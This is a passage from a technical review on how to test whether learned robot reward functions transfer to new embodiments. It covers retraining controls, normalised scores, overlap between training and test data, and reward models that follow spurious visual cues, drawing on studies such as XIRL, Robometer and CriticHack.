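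They varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward, for a total of 50 retraining runs. When the original policies trained longer, they got better, but the new policies got worse.

The quality of the clips may explain this. Most showed good running when the budget was 8 million steps, but they ranged from poor to good when it was 1 million. McKinney and colleagues think the reward trained on mostly good clips learned to distinguish one good run from another but had little information about how to progress from bad running to good, and a new policy starts out running badly. They did not test this explanation directly, and the effect did not appear clearly in their grid worlds. HalfCheetah also has a very simple ground-truth reward,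 and the retrained policies controlled the same body as the originals.

XIRL's reward trained new agents well even though it was learned only from successful videos, which might seem to contradict the explanation. One difference from clips of a runner already at full speed is that each sweeping video begins with untouched blocks and ends with all of them in the zone, so it covers the situations in which a new policy starts. A tester should therefore check whether the training videos include poor and early states, as well as how many videos show success.

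More recent results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a hand-written reward that has a known flaw. In a traffic task, for example, rewarding average speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that no one can merge. The method learns a correction from preferences between attempts by the current policy and attempts by a safe reference policy. It then trains the policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

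After the repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies from scratch in simulations of traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. With three seeds per task, the new policies were close to optimal on all three tasks. Training for longer than during the repair improved the results on the pandemic task, but on the insulin task it eventually made the policy worse. They therefore suggest training for the same number of steps as during the repair.

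That advice is hard to follow when the body changes, because a new body may need far more training. It is better to train well past the planned budget and report the whole learning curve, so that a late decline is visible. The repair method may be robust because each round collects preferences about the behaviour that the latest reward produced. Collecting those preferences on the test robot would train the reward on that robot, so the robot would no longer be held out.

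### Offline scores and trained policies

If scores on recordings reliably predicted the results of retraining, testers could skip retraining, which takes more computation. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown examined this on X-MAGICAL in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*. They held out the medium stick and trained rewards on videos of the other three agents. They trained most of the rewards on mixed-quality videos, which showed anything from no blocks to all three reaching the zone. They scored each reward on 400 recordings of the medium stick, then used it to train five new policies for 250,000 steps each.

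| Reward | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy | Policies trained on the medium stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences between videos | 0.80 | 0.85 | Good |
| XIRL on successful videos only | 0.78 | 0.84 | Best, consistently delivering all three blocks |
| XIRL on mixed-quality videos | 0.61 | 0.75 | Worst, with no block brought close to the zone |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 0.76 | Poor |
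| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 0.71 | Good, slightly behind the preference-based reward |
| Learned from ranked triplets of videos | 0.44 | 0.67 | Poor |

XIRL-Buckets sorts the mixed-quality videos into groups by how well the attempt went and compares frames only within a group. It scored lower than ordinary XIRL on the recordings (0.52 against 0.61) but trained far better policies. The two rewards that scored highest on the recordings also trained good policies, but anyone using the scores to choose among the other four would have rejected XIRL-Buckets, the only good one.

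Mattson and colleagues think ordinary XIRL failed because it assumes all videos end at the same stage. When some videos end in failure, the encoder learns to place those endings near the successful ones. In one failed attempt, the reward rose sharply at the end. They computed tau from the total reward over each video, which a short rise has little effect on.

Suppose the first 95 frames of a failed video score −0.9 each and the last 5 score −0.1, for a total of −86. A successful video of the same length averages −0.5 per frame and totals −50, so the reward ranks the two correctly. But a policy trained on this reward can learn to reach the failed ending in 10 steps and stay there for the other 90. Its total is 10 × (−0.9) + 90 × (−0.1) = −18, higher than the successful video's. The mistakenly high score of −0.1 applies to 5% of the frames in the failed video, but to 90% of the steps in the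 policy's attempt.

The reward learned from preferences had a different weakness, despite its high tau. It rose when blocks entered the zone and stayed flat in between. It also rose little after the second block. The policies learned to push as many blocks as possible in one go and did not seem to gain much by returning for the rest.

These policy results show that a reward can rank recordings of a new agent fairly well and still fail to train it. They cover only the medium stick, the easiest agent to hold out, so we can't infer from them how the rewards would do on the gripper.

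*Robometer* (2026) found better agreement between the two kinds of test. It trained three versions of its progress model on tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and tested them on the different tasks in LIBERO-90. The first version learned only to predict progress. The second also learned to choose the better of two videos, and the third learned both with failed attempts added to its training data. The gap in the table is the average difference between the final scores of successes and failures.

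| Version | VOC | Kendall's tau | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Progress, preferences and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The researchers then trained new policies from scratch on two of the unseen tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with five seeds each. The third version trained policies faster than the other two on both tasks, and two to four times as efficiently as a sparse reward for success. The third version's VOC is only slightly higher than the first's (0.98 against 0.96), but the two versions differ greatly in tau and the gap.

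The two studies are compatible. The LIBERO experiment compared versions of one model, and the best version had a much higher tau than the others. Mattson and colleagues compared different methods whose rewards rise at different points in the task, and the misleading difference was only 0.09. Offline scores are probably more useful for comparing versions of one reward than for comparing different kinds of reward. The LIBERO result concerns new tasks for a familiar arm, so it is only indirect evidence about new embodiments.

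### What can make transfer look better than it is

A retraining run can succeed largely because of parts of the experiment other than the learned reward. In X-MAGICAL, for example, the policy's inputs include each block's distance from the zone, which an engineer would use to write a reward by hand. A policy given this distance needs only a rough reward signal to learn to move blocks towards the zone. A robot with only a camera would also have to learn to recognise the blocks, and a noisy reward might not be good enough for that. Exact inputs still make sense for isolating the quality of the reward, provided the experimenter doesn't present the success rate as what a camera-based robot would achieve. A second run with images as the policy's input would show how much the success rate depends on the exact inputs.

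An easy task has a similar effect. If an arm often closes a drawer by bumping into it, almost any reward will seem to transfer. To compare learning speeds, *Robometer* uses two tasks on which a sparse reward eventually reaches nearly 100% success. On such tasks, the final success rate is weak evidence of the reward's quality.

The choice of training budget can hide failures too. Zakka and colleagues trained the long stick for 75,000 steps, the medium stick for 225,000, and the short stick and gripper for 500,000, because the agents learn at different rates. Budgets and attempt lengths can reasonably differ between agents, but an experimenter who picks them after seeing the learned reward's results can stop training when that reward looks best or continue until a weak reward catches up. To prevent this, the experimenter can set each agent's budget and attempt length from runs with the ground-truth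 reward, then use the same values for every reward.

The sparse ground-truth reward can be a weak standard for comparison. XIRL trained on successful videos beat it in Mattson and colleagues' test, as XIRL did in the original study.

Starting with a competent policy also makes the test easier. *Robometer* used its reward on a real Franka arm to improve π₀, a policy that already put a bowl on a table in 20% of attempts. Success rose to 85% in under 45 minutes of training, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the reward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. But π₀ stayed frozen, and a small new policy learned only to steer it, so most attempts probably looked like ordinary manipulation. A reward with serious errors in unusual states could do well here and still fail to train a policy from scratch.

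*Robometer* also tests its reward on the SO-101, an arm absent from the reward's training data. The policy learned from a fixed set of expert and poor demonstrations, and its success rate averaged 2.4 times that of the best alternative. Because the policy never collected its own experience, it couldn't seek out states that the reward overvalued. The test therefore shows that the reward can help a new robot learn from existing recordings, which is less demanding than guiding its exploration.

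For each reward in that experiment, the researchers tried three discount factors and reported the best version of the policy from the whole training run. All the rewards had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates are probably too high as estimates for a new robot. A tester can avoid using the test embodiment for these choices by making them on a training embodiment. To test the gripper, for example, the tester can first fit a reward to the short and long sticks and choose the settings that work best on the medium stick. The tester can then fit the final reward to all three sticks and train the gripper with those settings.

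### Reference rewards and a normalised score

The experimenter needs three other rewards to interpret the result, and should train new policies on each with the same inputs, budget, attempt length and number of seeds.

The null reward shows how often the robot succeeds without guidance. If all attempts have the same length, a constant is enough, because a reward that varied only with time would also give every policy the same total. The same-embodiment reward shows how well the method works when the training videos include the test robot. It should train on the same number of videos as the transferred reward, or the comparison will also measure the effect of extra data. If the transferred reward uses 3,000 videos of three agents, the same-embodiment reward could use 750 videos of each of those agents and 750 of the test robot. The ground-truth reward shows whether the policy can learn the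 task in the time available.

The retraining results can then be combined into one number:

normalised score = (transferred − null) / (same-embodiment − null)

Each term is the average ground-truth score of the policies trained on that reward. A normalised score of 0 means the transferred reward was no more useful than a constant reward, and 1 means leaving out the embodiment did not reduce policy performance. Suppose policies for a held-out gripper deliver 10% of the blocks with the null reward, 70% with the transferred reward and 85% with the same-embodiment reward. The normalised score is then (70 − 10) / (85 − 10) = 0.80.

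The choice of references can change the conclusion. If the sparse ground-truth reward reaches only 75% and the experimenter uses it in place of the same-embodiment reward, the score rises to 60/65 = 0.92. Leaving out the null reward can distort the result even more. On an easy task where the null, transferred and same-embodiment rewards reach 70%, 80% and 90%, the transferred reward achieves 89% of the same-embodiment result, but its normalised score is only 0.50.

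The disabled-ant results show the same problem with real numbers. If the lower reference is a return of 0 and the upper one is the ground-truth policy's return of 315.5, AIRL's score is 130.3/315.5 = 0.41. If the lower reference is instead the copied policy's return of −58.8, the score is 0.51. Neither is the score defined above, because Fu and colleagues reported no policy trained on a null reward and no reward learned from the disabled ant itself.

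Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar scale, on which 0 is their reference policy and 1 is a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. This scale suits tests of whether a repaired reward improves on existing behaviour. Their main plots cut off values below −1 for legibility, and they give the full values separately. Negative values matter in a transfer test because they mean that the learned reward led the robot away from the task and a constant reward would have been better.

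The normalised score should always appear with the four underlying results, because the same low score can have different causes. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Null | Transferred | Same-embodiment | Ground truth | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 80% | 85% | The reward does not transfer to this embodiment |
| 5% | 10% | 12% | 85% | The method fails even with a familiar embodiment |
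| 5% | 8% | 7% | 10% | The policy cannot learn the task with this budget |
| 75% | 79% | 80% | 85% | The task is too easy to test the reward |
| 5% | 75% | 80% | 40% | The reward transfers, and the ground-truth reward is too sparse to train on |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the same-embodiment reward is only a few points better than the null reward, so small changes in the results have large effects on the normalised score. In the fourth row, the score is 4/5 = 0.80, but it would be 0.40 if the transferred result were 77% instead of 79%. When the two references are this close, the experimenter should leave out the normalised score and choose a harder task or a better method.

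## Overlap between training and test demonstrations

A reward may do well on a held-out robot because little else in the test is new. The robot may work at the same table as the training robots, with the same objects starting and ending in the same places. Demonstration overlap is similarity between training and test demonstrations that lets a reward succeed without generalising. It can improve results on recordings and also in a retraining test, because a policy that always starts from familiar layouts will often produce familiar scenes.

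Overlap matters only if the claim is broader than the test. A factory that wants to replace one arm at a fixed workstation can reasonably test the reward on that workstation's usual layouts, even if they also appear in the training demonstrations. The same result would be weak evidence that the reward works for a new robot in someone's kitchen.

### Pieces of one episode in both sets

Video frames a moment apart are almost identical, so splitting a dataset frame by frame puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* (2026), a preprint on common errors in transfer research, gives an example in which a robot's actions were predicted from the internal features of its policy network. The predictions explained 46.1% of the variation in the actions with a frame-by-frame split, but only 19.2% when whole episodes were kept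 together, so more than half of the apparent accuracy came from memorising episodes.

If the training set contains no episodes of the test robot, this overlap can't affect the transferred reward directly, but it can affect the comparison with a same-embodiment reward. If that reward was trained on other frames from the test episodes, it will score too well, which makes the loss from transfer look larger than it is.

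Large datasets make the mistake easy because one episode can become many training examples. RBM-1M, the dataset of about a million trajectories used to train the Robometer reward model, contains 216,911 trajectories from only 34,098 long recordings of AgiBot robots. According to *Robometer*, the dataset includes the shorter steps of each recording separately and can also count several camera views of one episode as separate trajectories. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly turned 1.67 million episodes into 3.09 million segments to train a model that predicts the time left until a task is complete. The rule that all camera views of an execution stay in one set should therefore also cover its frames, clips and relabelled versions. A tester can apply this rule by giving every original episode an identifier before cutting it up.

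### Familiar layouts and final arrangements

Two separate episodes can still show nearly the same scene. Lee and colleagues note that many of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings, mostly repeat a single scene and setup. They took at most 1,200 episodes from each dataset to reduce overfitting. This limits the influence of any one scene, but the same scene can still appear in both the training and test sets. They also used different task descriptions for training and testing, but a robot can do two tasks with the same objects on the same table.

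Testers can avoid this overlap by splitting the data by layout as well as by episode. In a simulator, the random seed usually determines where the objects start, so seeds 1 to 800 could supply the training videos for every robot and seeds 801 to 1,000 the test videos. On a real table, the tester can mark out a grid and reserve some squares for testing.

The goal's location should also differ between the training and test videos. If a pot stands on the right in every training video, the reward may learn that the spoon belongs on the right rather than in the pot. Comparing two robots requires the same task, and Liu, Du and colleagues kept the task goals when they changed robots in RoboValue, but the pot can be moved without changing the task. The tester should also record the held-out robot putting the spoon where the pot stood in training, which should earn a low score.

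Current reward models often miss such errors. Liang and colleagues collected real failures in which robots handled the wrong object, put it in the wrong place or skipped a required step. Most of the models scored lower at telling rises in true progress from falls than a rule that always answers "rise", when rises and falls were weighted equally. None of the specialised reward models detected more than half of the falls in progress caused by wrong placement.

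### Demonstrators who work in the same way

Demonstrations also overlap when every demonstrator follows the same routine. Suppose all the training robots put a red block in a box, then a green one, then a blue one. A reward could learn to output 1/3 when the red block is in the box, 2/3 when the green one is and 1 when the blue one is. It would score a new robot correctly if that robot kept to the same order. If the robot started with the blue block, the reward would jump to 1 with two blocks still on the table.

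To check whether the reward treats the order of steps correctly, the tester can record the held-out robot doing them in several orders. If the task allows any order, the same amount of completed work should earn the same score, and if the order matters, a wrong order should score lower. Using several kinds of demonstrator, such as different human operators and partly trained policies, also helps. By contrast, X-MAGICAL's demonstrations all come from policies trained on the same ground-truth reward.

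Failures can also be too uniform. In its LIBERO experiment, *Robometer* created failures for both the training and test tasks by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise in the robot's actions. Adding these failures to the training data raised Kendall's tau by 0.18. In a separate comparison, adding failed attempts raised tau by only 0.10, from 0.54 to 0.64, when models were tested on real recordings with failures that people had collected. The larger gain on LIBERO may come partly from learning what a noisy replay looks like.

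### Indirect exposure to the test robot

Some datasets pair a video of a person doing a task with a video of a robot doing the same task. RBM-1M includes four such datasets with nearly 36,000 trajectories, partly to make the model less sensitive to differences between bodies. Training a reward on these pairs is sensible, but it can spoil a test. If the tester removes the robot's videos from the training data but keeps the human ones, the training data may still show the test objects, the table and the finished task. Both videos in a pair should therefore go into the same set.

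A goal image of the test robot gives the reward model even more information, because it shows the new body beside the finished task. Like XIRL's goal embedding, the image should come from a training robot. Robo-Dopamine normally uses a goal image, but *Robometer* tested it without one so that all the models had the same information.

A few demonstrations by the test robot have a similar effect. Training on data from the test setting can greatly improve a reward. Robometer's Kendall's tau on RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 robot failures and corrections, rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after the model trained further on that dataset. A few demonstrations would probably help less, but a result that depends on them should still appear separately from results with no data from the test robot.

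The test robot may also be a near-copy of a training robot, as X-MAGICAL's medium stick is. This may not be obvious from product names. For example, RBM-1M contains no robot listed as "Trossen", but it contains the WidowX and Mobile ALOHA, and Trossen Robotics makes the arms of both. A tester should compare photographs and dimensions as well as names.

### RBM-EVAL-OOD

*Robometer* tries to avoid several of these problems by testing on new recordings, called RBM-EVAL-OOD. "OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. *Robometer* points out that earlier reward models were mostly tested on held-back parts of their own training datasets, with familiar arms, camera angles or scenes. RBM-EVAL-OOD contains 976 trajectories recorded at three universities, with varied camera angles and six embodiments, including human hands. Three of the embodiments were absent from RBM-1M.

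The paper's appendix lists only 571 of these trajectories, from five robots, and Liang and colleagues also give the benchmark's size as 571. The next table shows the Robometer model's results on the six datasets in that list. VOC here is a Pearson correlation rather than a rank correlation, and Kendall's tau compares the final scores of failures, mediocre attempts and successes.

| Dataset | Trajectories | Robot in RBM-1M? | VOC | Kendall's tau |
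|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC Franka | 24 | Yes | 0.949 | 0.625 |
| MIT Franka | 304 | Yes | 0.945 | 0.572 |
| USC xArm | 36 | Yes | 0.980 | 0.750 |
| USC Koch | 150 | No | 0.967 | 0.477 |
| USC Trossen | 27 | No | 0.910 | 0.569 |
| UTD SO-101 | 30 | No | 0.916 | 0.867 |

The average tau is nearly the same for the three datasets with familiar robots (0.649) and the three with new ones (0.638), but differences between tasks could easily hide the effect of the robot. The SO-101 recordings show a few pick-and-place tasks, while the Koch recordings cover 20 tasks, and tau ranges from 0.477 to 0.867 among the new robots alone.

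The researchers also tested nine models on RBM-EVAL-ID, a set of unseen trajectories from the same sources as RBM-1M. Eight had a higher VOC on RBM-EVAL-OOD than on RBM-EVAL-ID. RoboReward-4B's VOC rose from 0.77 to 0.88, and the Robometer model's rose from 0.92 to 0.94. Only TOPReward's fell, from 0.42 to 0.40.

As in RoboValue, the new recordings were probably easier to score. Part of the difference for RoboReward-4B arises because the familiar data, RBM-EVAL-ID, includes three simulated sources, while RoboReward trained only on real robots. But its average VOC was only about 0.80 even on the six sources from Open X-Embodiment, which supplied most of its training data. Many older recordings also continue after the task is complete, which lowers VOC just as a pause does.

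The recordings were new, so the models could not have memorised them. But the models could still have benefited from familiar tasks or similar layouts, or produced a reward that tracks elapsed time. On RBM-EVAL-OOD, RoboReward-4B had a VOC of 0.88 but a tau of only 0.50. In Liang and colleagues' tests on other real recordings, its VOC was 0.81, but it detected only 4.4% of the decreases in true progress.

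### Robots new to the benchmark but not to the model

Prior training complicates the results on RBM-EVAL-OOD, as it does those on RoboValue. A robot absent from the benchmark's training recordings may still appear in the model's earlier training data. The Koch, Trossen and SO-101 robots are absent from RBM-1M, but the Robometer model began as Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model whose training data may have included them. TOPReward used a larger model from the same family, and *Robometer* lists TOPReward's training data as unknown.

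This earlier training seems to matter a lot. When the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a smaller network that had no such training, tau on RBM-EVAL-OOD fell from 0.64 to 0.01. The whole drop can't be due to pretraining, because the replacement was also smaller and designed differently, and it still received its images through a pretrained encoder. But if much of a reward's ability to handle new robots comes from pretraining, a list of the robot data used to train the reward can't show how new those robots are.

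Whether a robot counts as new also depends on which model is being tested. Huang and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on RBM-EVAL-OOD and reported an average tau of 0.704, with a perfect 1.000 on the Trossen recordings. Their training data differ from RBM-1M, and they list the datasets but not the robots in each. Readers would have to check those datasets to know whether the Trossen was new to this model.

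Testers who search a model's training list for a robot should look for its manufacturer and similar robots as well as its name. If the list is private, they can say only that the robot is new to the benchmark. Filming after the model's release guarantees new recordings but not a new robot. A stronger test uses a body that didn't exist when the model was trained, such as an unusually shaped gripper that the tester designs and prints.

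### Do more training embodiments make a reward more invariant?

Zakka and Zeng state that more varied embodiments in the training videos make the reward more invariant and robust. This is plausible, since a cue that works for only one body is less useful when the videos show several. But their tests on held-out agents always used three training agents, so they don't show how the reward changes as that number grows.

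Adding embodiments usually adds data, which makes it harder to test whether variety itself improves transfer. If each X-MAGICAL agent supplies 1,000 videos, a reward trained on three agents uses three times as many videos as a reward trained on one. An added agent may also happen to resemble the test agent. The extra videos or the resemblance could improve the result even if variety doesn't help.

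*Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* separated the effect of more training bodies from the effect of more data, though it studied policies and not rewards. Transfer to a new body at first seemed to improve as the number of training bodies grew. The preprint then fixed the total number of training episodes and compared spreading them over more bodies with concentrating them on fewer. Spreading them out gave slightly worse results, by 0.010 with 30 episodes, 0.024 with 60 and 0.063 with 120, so the apparent benefit of variety had come from the extra data. The datasets were small and came from a single research programme, mostly in simulation. A policy also has to learn how to move each body, whereas a reward does not. The result is a good reason to control for quantity but weak evidence that variety doesn't help rewards.

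The closest evidence about rewards concerns the variety of tasks. Huang and colleagues trained some versions of their model on a fraction of the episodes from every task, and others on every episode from a fraction of the tasks, with similar total amounts of data. On unseen tasks, adding episodes of the same tasks soon stopped reducing the error, while adding tasks kept reducing it. So variety can matter more than quantity, at least when the test also varies the task.

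X-MAGICAL would allow the same comparison for embodiments. To test transfer to the gripper, an experimenter could fix the total at about 1,000 training videos and use 1,000 from one stick, 500 from each of two, or 333 from each of three. Trying every combination of sticks requires seven training sets and would show whether one stick is especially useful. Training five policies per set would take 35 runs, or about 28 hours at the speed of the original XIRL experiments with five runs at a time.

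### Measuring the effect of overlap

Even after careful splitting, a tester should search for the training video most similar to each test video. Comparing whole images can miss duplicates because the robot looks different. Comparing the opening frames before the arm enters, or covering the arm in both images, works better. In a simulator, the tester can compare the objects' coordinates directly. To set a threshold for duplicates, the tester can set up one layout twice, film it both times and measure the difference. In a retraining test, the tester can run the same search on the scenes that the new policy reaches.

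A retrieval-only reward shows how far simple matching can go. It finds the training frame most similar to the current one and copies its progress label:

r(x) = y_k, where k = argmin_i ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x_i)‖.

Here x is the current image, x_i is a training image with label y_i, and ψ is a general-purpose image encoder. If this reward does as well as the learned one, the test gives no evidence that the learned reward can do more than match images.

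In an invented example, a test set has 200 pairs of recordings of a held-out gripper, each with one success and one failure from the same starting layout. For 120 of the pairs, the search finds a nearly identical layout in the training videos. The table shows how many pairs each reward ranks correctly.

| Test pairs | Learned reward | Retrieval-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| 120 with a near-duplicate | 114 (95%) | 108 (90%) |
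| 80 without one | 56 (70%) | 44 (55%) |
| All 200 | 170 (85%) | 152 (76%) |

Removing the near-duplicates lowers the learned reward's accuracy from 85% to 70%. On the remaining pairs, the retrieval-only reward does little better than guessing, so the learned reward probably generalises, but 85% is an overestimate of how well.

The 80 remaining pairs might simply be harder. To find out, the tester can remove the near-duplicates from the training set, retrain the reward and evaluate it on the same test set. Because losing any training data could lower accuracy, the tester should also train a reward with the same number of unrelated videos removed instead. If accuracy on the 120 pairs falls from 95% to 72% without the near-duplicates but only to 94% without the unrelated videos, overlap accounts for most of the reward's advantage on those pairs. If accuracy stays near 95% in both cases, the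 120 pairs were just easier to judge.

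## Visual features shared by training and test scenes

Test scenes can still look like training scenes after near-duplicate layouts are removed. The blocks may start in new places but have the same colours, on the same background, below the same goal marker. A learned reward can then work on a new embodiment simply because everything except the embodiment looks the same as in training.

X-MAGICAL is an extreme case because all four agents work under the same overhead camera and the goal is always the pink zone at the top of the image. Suppose a reward counts the block-coloured pixels inside the zone and divides by the number that three blocks would fill. If each block fills 400 pixels and the zone contains 800 block-coloured pixels, the reward is 800/1,200 = 0.67, which is also the ground-truth score for two blocks out of three. The two scores differ only when a block straddles the edge of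 the zone or an agent covers part of a block. This reward contains no information about any agent's body, so it would transfer to all four.

One could call the pixel counter a legitimate description of the task, since the task is to get the blocks into the zone, their colour shows where they are in the image, and transfer requires ignoring the robot's body. One could also call it a cue that accompanies the task only in this scene, because if someone painted the blocks grey, the score would fall to 0 even with all three in the zone.

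The pixel counter supports the claim that a reward works for a new robot in this scene, but not the claim that it can recognise swept-up debris in general. Results from the original scene can't settle the broader claim because the colour and the blocks always move together there. To separate them, a tester has to change the colour while the blocks stay in place, and move the blocks while the colour stays in place.

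### How far general visual features go

Testing an encoder that never trained on a benchmark can help show how much learning the benchmark requires. Zakka and colleagues took a network trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and used distances between its embeddings as a reward, with no further training. When the demonstrations came from the learner's own embodiment, policies learned faster with XIRL's reward than with the ImageNet reward. But XIRL's encoder also starts from ImageNet weights, so the comparison shows what training on the videos adds but not how much of XIRL's performance comes from general visual features.

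A second control used SimCLR, a method that trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to altered copies of one image and different embeddings to different images. Zakka and colleagues compared a SimCLR encoder trained only on the X-MAGICAL videos with one trained only on ImageNet. The ImageNet encoder did much better on the long stick, but both did poorly on the medium stick. XIRL did significantly better than either.

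The long stick can sweep up all three blocks in one push, so a reward may need to do little more than score an image higher for looking more like the finished scene. General features seem enough for that. Success with the long stick is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has learned anything specific to the task, and the medium stick is a better test.

The controls don't show whether XIRL's own encoder depends on the benchmark's colours. Training on these videos could have made it better at tracking the task, or at tracking colours that always accompany the task. Zakka and colleagues varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the training images and turned some of them grey, which should discourage dependence on exact colours. Checking whether this was enough required a test in a changed scene.

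### New colours, shapes and layouts

*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* reports such a test. The original X-MAGICAL scene, called Standard, varies only the blocks' positions. A new version, Diverse, also gives each block one of four colours, one of six shapes, a random orientation and a size between 0.75 and 1.25 times the original. The researchers trained rewards on three agents in Standard, then trained policies for the fourth agent in Diverse.

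GraphIRL replaces the image with the corners of a box around each object and the distances between the objects, so colour and texture never enter the reward. Like XIRL, it then aligns videos by cycle-consistency. With the gripper held out, policies succeeded in 58% of attempts with GraphIRL's reward and 35% with XIRL's. With the long stick held out, the rates were 99% and 56%. The two methods did about equally well when the training and test scenes matched, so XIRL's disadvantage came with the change of scene. XIRL's usual colour variation, which was also used here, evidently didn't prevent this.

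GraphIRL had an advantage during policy training because it took the boxes from the simulator's exact object positions, while XIRL worked from pixels. Diverse also changes the blocks' size and shape, which can make them harder to push and to recognise. XIRL's lower success rates therefore can't be attributed to colour alone. In the reverse test, with rewards trained in Diverse and policies in Standard, GraphIRL did better for three of the four agents.

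The same researchers also changed the pushing task on which XIRL had taught a simulated arm from human videos. They moved the goal to a random position in each attempt and removed the sparse reward that had supplemented the learned one. XIRL's success rate was then 12.5%, compared with 45.5% for GraphIRL and 61.3% for a hand-written reward. The missing sparse reward may explain part of XIRL's poor result. The moving goal is another likely cause, because XIRL compares every image with a single average of the demonstrations' final frames, and a completed attempt no longer resembles that average when the goal is somewhere else.

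Other learned rewards can also fail in a new scene. In *RoboScape-R*, Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025) plotted the output of a small reward network during a successful attempt in a scene absent from its training data, and described the signal as meaningless. In RoboValue, Liu, Du and colleagues changed the robot and the scene separately and found that the models' weaknesses persisted under both changes.

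To find out which part of a scene matters, a tester has to change one part at a time. MAGICAL, the benchmark that X-MAGICAL extends, was built for this. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) recorded ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks from one fixed starting scene. They then tested policies trained on these demonstrations in variants that each randomise one aspect of the scene. The next table shows average scores for two methods, on a scale where a perfect demonstrator scores 1. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

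| Test scene | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Positions shifted slightly | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New block shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| New block colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |

New colours lowered scores much more than new shapes did, and a new layout lowered them the most. Training on images with randomly varied colours hardly helped with new colours. These scores are for policies, and they vary widely between tasks. A new layout might affect a reward less, because only a policy has to find new movements for it.

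Toyer and colleagues also show that whether a reward should ignore a change in colour depends on the task. In one task, the robot has to push a block into the opposite corner, and the block's colour is irrelevant. In another, it has to collect only the blocks that match the colour of the goal zone.

### Rewards that follow the wrong cue

A learned reward can match the true reward almost perfectly and still depend on features other than those that determine the true reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted a network to the true reward in a small grid world. The goal block appeared in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earned 1 for reaching and covering it and 0 otherwise. The network received the images from before and after each step. On ordinary play, its output closely matched the true reward.

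The researchers then computed how strongly the output responded to each pixel. The network depended mainly on the image after the step, although the true rule also depends on the earlier image, which shows where the goal was. They suspected the network had learned a simpler rule, which gives 1 whenever no goal block is visible. In ordinary play, the goal disappears only when the agent covers it, so the two rules give the same output.

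Tests on edited images confirmed the suspicion. The output was close to 1 when the goal was deleted, although it should have been 0, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent was on one of them, although it should have been 1.

Yet the wrong rule could train a good policy. In a new grid world with two goals, the network gave a reward of about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere. These incorrect values were still in the right order, and new policies trained on them did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned reward would fail badly if the world contained an object that deleted the goals, because the policy would learn to go to that object.

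They found another cue in Seaquest, an Atari game. The learned reward depended mostly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. Without the display, the reward became much noisier, but policies trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for policies trained on the true reward in the same version of the game. Editing an image can therefore show what a reward depends on, but measuring how much that matters for a policy requires retraining.

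Robot reward models have similar weaknesses. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Robometer scores the right action on the wrong object as a success. In one simulated task, a robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube is nearby. When the decoy was a slightly different red, Robometer gave stacks of the wrong cube an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. After the robot was trained on this reward, the share of attempts that ended with the wrong cube on the block rose from 20% to 69%.

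Luo and colleagues then kept the reward model but changed the images. After each attempt, they moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, rendered the frames again and scored the new images. The average score for wrong stacks fell from 0.67 to 0.01, while the average for correct stacks stayed at 0.55. Policies trained on these scores never stacked the wrong cube in the final evaluation, and their success rate rose from 19% to 82%. As a control, the researchers rendered the final scene a second time without moving anything. Training on those scores still increased the number of wrong stacks, so the improvement came from moving the objects, not the extra rendering.

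This fault was easy to miss because training on the ordinary Robometer reward eliminated the wrong stacks when the two cubes swapped places. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions, whichever cube the robot had used. With a blue decoy, the score depended more on which cube the robot had used. Robometer therefore seems to use colour, but not precisely enough to outweigh its bias towards one position when the cubes look alike.

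A second task, opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, produced the same kind of error on a physical Franka arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer in simulation, and 10.8% after training on the re-rendered version. Success also rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, so a tester who looked only at the success rate would have seen an improvement. These experiments used the same robot throughout, but they show that a reward can follow the wrong object, which could also happen with a new embodiment.

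### What an identity probe measures

Another approach is to test whether the encoder's embeddings reveal which robot is in the image. One might expect them not to if the reward ignores the robot's body. Researchers train a separate classifier, called an identity probe, to identify the robot from the embedding alone. If the probe does no better than guessing, they may conclude that the embedding is independent of the body.

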